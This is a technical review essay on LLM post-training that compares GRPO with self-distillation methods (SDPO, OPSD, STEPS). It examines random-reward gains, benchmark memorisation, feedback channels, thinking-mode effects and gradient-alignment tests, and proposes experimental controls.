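RandomCalculation does not distinguish between the explanations as well as Wu and colleagues suggest. Its problems differ from those in MATH-500 in difficulty as well as novelty, and the model typically gives tokens in 10-step problems a probability of only about 0.5. If the clipping argument is right, random rewards should do little for such tokens whether or not the model has seen the problems. A better test would use new problems that the model already solves confidently.

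Later studies found gains that neither explanation fully covers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. It proposes that random rewards do less damage to accurate models, which produce fewer wrong answers to reinforce by accident. Its case against contamination is weaker, because it argues that the training problems were clean, while the concern is mainly about the test problems. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although that model reasoned differently from Qwen.

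*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. It compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding more task-focused data. Both checkpoints trained on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards, in 16 runs per combination, and were tested on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

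| Source of the rollouts | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best of 16 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

Memorised test answers can't explain these gains, because the problems were new, and differences in rollout quality can't either, because both checkpoints received the same rollouts. But the 80% result is exceptional. That run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 in its row must have gained only about 0.4 points on average. Random rewards sometimes bring out a skill that the later checkpoint already had, but not reliably.

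In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they replaced the instruction too, accuracy never went above 23%. Training on meaningless questions can't teach arithmetic, so in the successful runs the model probably learned to work step by step and present a final answer.

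*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, describes the cause of random-reward gains as unresolved, partly because the studies differed in their prompts, clipping and models. There is strong evidence that Qwen2.5 memorised much of MATH-500, but the claim that contamination explains every random-reward gain no longer holds.

Memorisation may also affect the self-distillation studies, since Wu and colleagues report similar signs of it in Qwen3. Three of the five benchmarks in the STEPS study correspond to ones that Qwen2.5 had partly memorised (MATH-500, AIME 2024 and an AMC set). However, forgetting memorised answers is unlikely to be the main reason SDPO failed in that study, because SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score slightly more on the newer AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

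### The same mathematics data in Qwen3 and Gemma 3

Even with correct rewards, training on the same dataset can have opposite side effects on different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026). Both runs used GRPO for 200 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many coding, knowledge, planning and general-ability tasks, one improved and the other declined.

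Cheng and colleagues explain this by how training changes a model's choice of strategy. In their simplified model, long training removes every strategy except those that the training problems favour most. The remaining strategies keep their original proportions. If a response succeeds whenever its strategy suits the task, the success rate on a new task becomes

$$\frac{\text{original probability of strategies that training favours and the task needs}}{\text{original probability of all strategies that training favours}}.$$

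Two made-up models show how this can produce opposite results.

| Strategy | Favoured by training | Works on the new task | Probability in model 1 | Probability in model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | Yes | Yes | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| C | No | Yes | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| D | No | No | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Before training, model 1 succeeds 40% of the time and model 2 succeeds 60% of the time, in both cases with B or C. Training leaves only A and B, so only B still leads to success. Model 1's success rate therefore rises to $0.3/0.4=75\%$, while model 2's falls to $0.1/0.4=25\%$.

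Real training is less extreme. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in Qwen's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Cheng and colleagues did this analysis only for Qwen, so it can't show that strategy choice caused the difference from Gemma.

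The two models also differ in more than family, since Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been instruction-tuned and Qwen3-14B-Base had not. Some of Qwen's gains on other tasks could come from learning to answer questions in the expected form, which Gemma could already do. Training the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B on the same data would help separate the effect of family from that of earlier post-training.

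### A minimum design for a general claim

A reinforcement-learning configuration can transfer across model families without being retuned for each one. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to improve factual recall, with the same configuration for every model. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose by 16.2 points with Llama-3.1-8B, 14.1 with OLMo-2-7B, 12.7 with Qwen2.5-7B and 15.0 with Qwen2.5-72B. On the much harder SimpleQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than a point.

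The method produced a gain in every model family with reused settings, which shows that it works without special tuning. SDPO's failure on SmolLM3 is less informative, even though that study also reused its settings.

Having only three model families also limits how general a claim can be. In the STEPS study, SDPO scored 15.4 points below GRPO on Qwen3 (averaging the two sizes), 19.0 below on SmolLM3 and 1.0 above on Llama. If these three families were a random sample, the 95% interval for SDPO's average difference from GRPO across all families would run from about −38 to +15 points. STEPS beat GRPO by 1.5 to 2.8 points on all four models, and the same calculation gives an interval from 0.7 to 3.6. Those gains are small but consistent, so they support a general claim better. The calculation favors STEPS because it uses the better of two versions for each Qwen3 model.

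A claim that one method is generally better than another therefore needs at least the following:

1. **Three model families.** At least one should come from outside Qwen, and at least one should have had no training in long reasoning. Two sizes of Qwen3 count as one family. If the claim is about size, one family needs several sizes with similar earlier post-training.

2. **Tuning within each family.** Both methods need the same search, starting with three learning rates. With three families, that takes 18 runs. Retraining each chosen configuration with three new seeds takes another 18.

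3. **Benchmarks newer than every model in the comparison.** AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, two months before Qwen3's release, so it doesn't qualify for Qwen3. AIME 2026 does, but its 30 problems need other new problems alongside them. The partial-prompt test is a cheap check for older benchmarks, and generated problems are a useful supplement.

4. **A random-reward control in each family.** *Spurious Rewards* recommends this in its 2026 conference version. If random rewards produce most of the gain, the benchmark can't show that the method's training signal is useful. Mao and colleagues' results vary so much between runs that one control run isn't enough. Three per family add nine runs.

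5. **Separate results for each family.** An average would hide the difference between Llama and SmolLM3.

The whole experiment takes 45 runs. At the speed of Adhinarta and colleagues' SDPO runs, it would take one eight-GPU machine five to six days for science questions and 75 days for coding. A group without that much compute can still publish a useful result for one model family if it limits its claim to that family.

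## Transfer between feedback channels

Changing the feedback in the teacher's prompt changes a self-distillation method, even if the loss and hyperparameters stay the same, because the student gets different targets. A gain with error messages therefore does not guarantee a gain with correct programs, or vice versa.

Some settings suit only one kind of feedback. OPSD can stop each rollout at 1,024 tokens because its teacher already has a reference solution. If the feedback came from running the student's program, the same limit would ruin training, because truncated programs mostly produce syntax errors. Reward-only methods have similar problems. For example, FAITH's rewards for short factual answers produced a model that wrote biographies only a few words long.

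### One failed program, four channels

Hübotter and colleagues show a failed program that Qwen3-8B wrote during SDPO training. The program is given a string of 0s and 1s, with an imaginary extra 1 at each end. It may turn one block of 1s surrounded by 0s into 0s, and then one block of 0s surrounded by 1s into 1s. It must return the largest number of 1s it can reach.

The model's program has two mistakes. It adds up characters instead of numbers, so Python stops with a type error on the input 11000. It also treats the ends of the string as 0s, so even with the type error fixed, it would count five 1s for this input. The right answer is 2, because no block qualifies for the first step.

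Suppose two of the eight rollouts for this problem passed. GRPO then gives each failed rollout an advantage of −0.58. The table shows what each feedback channel would provide for this program.

| Channel | GRPO | Self-distillation teacher | Teacher if all eight rollouts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail score | −0.58 on every token | At most a note that the program failed | The same note |
| Runtime error | −0.58 on every token | The type error, its line number and the input 11000 | The same error |
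| Successful sibling rollout | −0.58 on every token | A working program by the same model | Nothing |
| Reference solution | −0.58 on every token | A working program from the dataset | The same program |

If all eight fail, GRPO's advantage is zero whatever the channel.

The error message identifies the line that crashed but contains nothing about the ends of the string. If the model fixed the crash, its next attempt would get a "wrong answer" message, which in this environment includes the expected output. A working program reveals both mistakes at once, but it may also lead the teacher to mark down correct code that takes a different approach. This risk is probably greater with a reference solution, because someone else wrote it.

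A sibling rollout needs no more information from the environment than the pass/fail score that identifies it.

### SDPO with and without error messages

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO with and without text feedback from the environment. For science questions and tool use, the environment returned only a score, so the teacher learned from correct rollouts. For LiveCodeBench, it also returned error messages, failed inputs and expected outputs. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO led GRPO by 1.7 points without text feedback and by 7.6 points with it. This is weak evidence that the text helps, because the tasks, divergence, learning rate and number of optimiser steps also differed.

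An ablation on LiveCodeBench changed only the teacher's prompt. The students trained for up to 60 steps. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training | Student's entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error output | 32.5 ± 0.5 | 39.9 ± 1.1 | 0.40 |
| Correct rollout | 42.4 ± 1.0 | 42.6 ± 1.3 | 0.41 |
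| Error output and correct rollout | 42.5 ± 1.2 | 48.3 ± 1.4 | 0.38 |
| Both, plus the student's failed answer | 39.3 ± 0.8 | 44.5 ± 1.3 | 0.23 |

With correct rollouts alone, SDPO ended close to the 41.2% that GRPO reached at step 80. Most of SDPO's lead on coding therefore seems to depend on the error text. In a coding environment that returns only a score, SDPO would probably perform much closer to GRPO.

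Adding error output to a correct rollout raised the untrained teacher's accuracy by 0.1 points and the trained student's by 5.7 points. This makes sense if the runs followed SDPO's published template, which includes error output only when no rollout has succeeded. On such hard problems the teacher still rarely writes a correct program, but it can lower the probability of the line that crashed. Testing the teacher's accuracy before training would not have shown this benefit.

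Showing the teacher the student's failed answer was harmful. It raised the share of cases in which the teacher got the same output from the environment as the student's first attempt from 10.1% to 30.0%, and it made the student's answers less varied.

The text also helped without token-by-token credit. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the teacher's signal over each rollout, giving every token in it the same advantage, SDPO did worse than usual but still beat GRPO. All these scores come from training problems, and SDPO's gains on them did not carry over to unseen coding problems.

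### Learning before the first success

Error text should matter most when every rollout fails. To test this, Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one LiveCodeBench problem at a time and counted the attempts until its first correct program. They used 19 problems that the untrained model had less than a 50% chance of solving at least once in 64 independent attempts. For nine of these, the chance was below 3%.

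The table shows how often SDPO, independent sampling, and a multi-turn conversation found a solution within 2,750 attempts. In the multi-turn conversation, the model's prompt accumulates feedback from earlier attempts.

| Method | All 19 problems | Nine hardest |
|---|---|---|
| SDPO | 78% | 53.2% |
| Independent sampling | 72.3% | 41.5% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 68.4% | 35.6% |

On 15 of the 19 problems, the untrained teacher never wrote a correct program after one round of feedback, so SDPO's successes must have come from many small updates. SDPO was the only method to solve one of the problems, which it first solved after 321 attempts.

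SDPO's average benefit over independent sampling was modest. It needed 894 attempts per problem compared with 1,145, counting each unsuccessful run as 2,750 attempts, and it was slower on eight of the 19 problems. The conversation used the same kind of feedback but kept it in the prompt, so SDPO's advantage over the conversation comes from training on the feedback. Part of that advantage may be due to memory limits, because the conversation had to drop its oldest feedback after roughly 1,000 attempts.

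The experiment doesn't show that the model learned from the content of the error messages, because almost any update that makes failed programs less likely could push it towards new approaches. Training with error messages from unrelated programs would test whether the content matters.

### The right solution, no solution or the wrong one

Adhinarta and colleagues ran a control of this kind for OPSD. They ran the teacher with thinking on or off, and its prompt contained the correct solution, no solution, or the solution to another problem. The student always trained with thinking off. They trained each version with four seeds and tested it with thinking on and off on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in percent.

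| Teacher's thinking mode | Solution in its prompt | Test with thinking on | Test with thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| On | Right one | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| On | None | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| On | Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Off | Right one | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Off | None | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Off | Another problem's | 64.9 | 19.1 |

With thinking on, all six versions gained between 1.4 and 2.2 points, so this test can't show which ingredient matters. Even applying the loss to only the last 10% of each rollout's tokens produced the same gain, with or without the right solution.

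The tests with thinking off are more informative. A teacher in thinking mode raised accuracy by 13.8 points with the right solution and by 25.3 points without it. A teacher with the solution but without thinking mode raised accuracy by 0.2 points. Thinking mode alone was therefore enough to produce the gain, but the right solution alone was not.

The students' answers show how this happened. Qwen3 has thinking and non-thinking modes in one set of weights, and when thinking is off, the chat template inserts an empty thinking block before the answer. After training with a thinking teacher, the student often reasoned at length anyway, gave an answer, closed a thinking block it had never opened, and then wrote a tidy solution. The stray closing tag appeared in 25% to 40% of the trained Qwen3-8B students' answers, but never in those of the untrained model or the GRPO models. Average answer length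 rose from 3,580 tokens to between 9,750 and 15,493.

OPSD had thus taught the model to think in the mode meant for direct answers. This has limited practical value, because switching thinking on gives 63.1% without any training.

The other Qwen3 sizes show the same pattern in tests with thinking off.

| Model | Untrained | Thinking teacher, right solution | Thinking teacher, no solution | Thinking teacher, another problem's solution | Non-thinking teacher, right solution |
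|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.1 | 19.5 | 12.3 | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.0 | 45.8 | 34.4 | 46.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8 | 50.8 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 23.8 |

Removing the reference solution from the teacher's prompt hurt the two smaller models. But the text introducing the solution remained, followed by a blank space, which may have confused them. Inserting another problem's solution is a better control because it fills the space without revealing the answer. With a thinking teacher, this worked at least as well as using the right solution at all four model sizes.

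Olmo-3-7B-Instruct has no thinking switch, so Adhinarta and colleagues compared two teachers, Olmo itself and a separate thinking model from the same family. Averaged over the three solution conditions, accuracy rose by 3.6 points with Olmo as its own teacher and by 13.8 with the thinking model. With itself as teacher, Olmo gained 3.3 points even without a solution. Some of this gain may come from the teacher's prompt, which also includes instructions to explore different approaches and backtrack.

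Solutions may still be useful to some teachers despite these results. OPSD trains on the first 1,024 tokens of a rollout, where a solution may rarely determine the next token, and the cap on the loss reduces the effect of the largest disagreements between student and teacher. The ablation didn't vary either setting.

### A conflicting result without thinking mode

The README in Zhao and colleagues' repository reports a large gain where the MIT study found almost none. With thinking off for both student and teacher, Qwen3-8B's average on the same three competitions rose from 19.0% to 34.3% after 50 steps, then fell to 27.0% by step 100. These runs used code that included the March bug fixes. The two groups' scores before training are almost equal, so differences in evaluation are unlikely to explain the conflict.

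The cap on the loss could explain this. Zhao and colleagues set it to 0.0000001 for this model, while Adhinarta and colleagues used 0.06. A cap on each vocabulary entry removes the gradient of any contribution above it, as in the earlier three-token example. A cap of 0.0000001 removes the gradient of nearly all positive contributions, and the remaining negative contributions push probability towards tokens that the student already favours more than the teacher does.

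Training at this cap is therefore no longer ordinary imitation of the teacher. It might still raise scores by making the student more confident, because test answers were sampled at temperature 1.0, where an occasional unlikely token can spoil a long solution. A run with the same cap but a solution to a different problem would show whether the right solution helped.

### Comparing gradients

An ideal self-distillation teacher would push the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning. Adhinarta and colleagues tested this by comparing the directions themselves. Let $J(\theta)$ be the model's expected reward on held-out problems, and let $g$ be the direction in which a training method would move the weights. For a small step size $\eta$,

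$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\nabla J\cdot g=\eta\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between $\nabla J$ and $g$. Everything on the right except the cosine is positive. A small enough step therefore raises the held-out reward if the cosine is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative.

The gradient $\nabla J$ was estimated from GRPO's gradient on the test problems, and $g$ from each method's gradient on its training problems. The learning rate was zero, so all measurements describe the starting model. For mathematics, both GRPO gradients came from runs with thinking off.

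| Model and task | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | +0.118 ± 0.050 | OPSD: −0.172 to −0.157 |
| Qwen3-8B, coding | +0.121 ± 0.011 | SDPO: −0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B, coding | +0.070 ± 0.042 | SDPO: +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, coding | +0.422 ± 0.091 | SDPO: +0.062 ± 0.028 |

The right solution made no difference here either. With a thinking teacher, OPSD's cosine on Qwen3-8B was −0.160 with the right solution and −0.157 with another problem's solution. All 24 OPSD measurements across four Qwen3 sizes were negative, but they are far from independent because the six for each model share one estimate of $\nabla J$. On Olmo, OPSD's cosines were slightly positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

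Noise pulls the measured cosines toward zero. Adhinarta and colleagues report the variance of the gradient across four seeds divided by the squared length of the average gradient, a ratio that would be about 4 for pure noise. For the held-out mathematics gradient on Qwen3-8B it was 3.666, so noise makes up $3.666/4\approx92\%$ of that gradient's squared length. The true gradient is about $\sqrt{1-3.666/4}\approx0.29$ times as long as the measured one, which shrinks every cosine by roughly the same factor. OPSD's training gradients have almost no noise, so its true cosine may be nearer −0.55 than −0.16. GRPO's training gradients are also noisy, so its cosines shrink even more, and noise therefore can't explain why GRPO looks better aligned.

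The test predicts the effect of training only some of the time. It correctly gave GRPO positive values on coding, where it improved on new problems with all three models. But OPSD with a thinking teacher raised Qwen3-8B's thinking-off accuracy by 14 to 25 points despite a clearly negative cosine, and SDPO lowered Olmo's accuracy on new problems by 9.9 points despite a slightly positive one.

The test can disagree with the result of training because it describes an infinitesimal step from the starting model, while training takes hundreds of steps. A change such as learning to think at length may lower the reward before raising it. The optimiser, AdamW, also doesn't move along the raw gradient. Suppose $\nabla J=(1,1,1)$ and $g=(-3,1,1)$. Their dot product is −1, so a small step along $g$ lowers the reward. Adam rescales each coordinate, so its first step is close to $(-1,1,1)$. The dot product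 is then +1, and a small step in that direction raises the reward. The mathematics test also used gradients for all the weights, although the OPSD runs trained only LoRA adapters.

The test suggests that OPSD's teacher on Qwen3 is not the ideal one that the theory assumes. It is weaker evidence about the outcome of training, which measuring Adam's actual update at several checkpoints would predict better.

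### Brief guidance from an annotator

STEPS, the method of Wang and colleagues, uses a narrower kind of feedback. An annotator model receives the problem, the rollout and its pass/fail result, then marks up to three important passages and gives each a short label, such as "missed case" or "substitution". The locations of these passages determine where the distillation loss applies, and only the labels go into the teacher's prompt. Distillation ends by step 40, and training continues with GRPO alone.

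The gain depends on the annotator. The table shows differences from GRPO for Qwen3-8B, in percentage points.

| Annotator | Five-benchmark average | Four mathematics benchmarks | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3.5-plus, a stronger outside model | +2.76 | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| The model in training | +1.90 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.09 | +0.5 | +3.6 |
| The untrained Qwen3-8B | +0.92 | +0.4 | +2.9 |

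Every annotator prevented most of the drop in GPQA-Diamond score that GRPO caused. The gains in mathematics varied more and didn't depend only on the annotator's size, since the 8-billion-parameter model being trained did better as an annotator than Qwen3-32B. An annotator that changes with the student may recognise the student's current mistakes better, but with only one training run per annotator, the difference could be due to chance. STEPS also relies on an outside model's judgement when qwen3.5-plus annotates, so only the versions in which Qwen3-8B annotates are pure self-distillation. Using the model being trained as the annotator added an estimated 2.7% to training time.

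Wang and colleagues checked whether the locations matter by training Qwen3-1.7B on random passages and on passages the annotator had not marked, with the same share of tokens. Training on either led to worse results on validation problems than training on the marked errors. This is good evidence that the annotator's choice of passage carries information.

The labels have not been tested this way. The teacher's prompt also includes advice to be careful or to make reasoning explicit, which could help regardless of the label. Two more detailed kinds of feedback, free-form critiques and general grading criteria, did worse in earlier trials.

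STEPS also depends on the student and teacher using the same thinking mode. When the student trained with thinking off and the teacher had it on, as in OPSD, the average with thinking on fell from 81.51% to 75.79%, below GRPO's 78.75%.

### Feedback from users

Some tasks have no automatic check. Adhinarta and colleagues limit their criticism to tasks with verifiable answers and name *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) as an example of self-distillation on other tasks. A user who replies "Don't include n" gives the teacher a specific correction, as in the SDPO paper's example. GRPO would need a second model to turn the reply into a score, and software can't identify a successful sibling rollout without a checker.

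The case for self-distillation is stronger when feedback comes from users, because the alternatives are weaker. But the evidence is harder to judge, because people or another model must evaluate the results. Users' messages can also be wrong, and Hübotter and colleagues warn that SDPO may not learn from misleading feedback.

### Controls for the content of feedback

A gain over GRPO can't show that a model learned from the content of its feedback, because the teacher's prompt, thinking mode and loss also differ from GRPO's. Several controls can separate these causes.

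| Control | What it tests | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from another problem | Whether the content must fit the problem | No loss for OPSD with a thinking teacher; no published result for SDPO or STEPS |
| One kind of feedback removed | Whether that kind adds anything | Removing error text cost SDPO 5.7 points |
| Same thinking mode for student and teacher | Whether the gain is a change of mode | OPSD's thinking-off gain disappeared in the MIT runs |
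| Random passages | Whether the location matters | Lower validation accuracy for STEPS |

Swapping the feedback between problems is the most useful control because it keeps the prompt's format and typical length. The swapped text should be the same kind as the original. For example, an error message should be replaced with one from another program.

For SDPO on coding, the full comparison needs five versions of the teacher's prompt: the usual one, one with swapped error messages, one with swapped sibling solutions, one with both swapped, and one with no feedback. Running each version with four seeds for 80 steps per run would take one eight-GPU machine about 13 days at the speed of the MIT runs. The test problems should be new to the model, because the student could raise its score on the training problems just by memorising a sibling solution.
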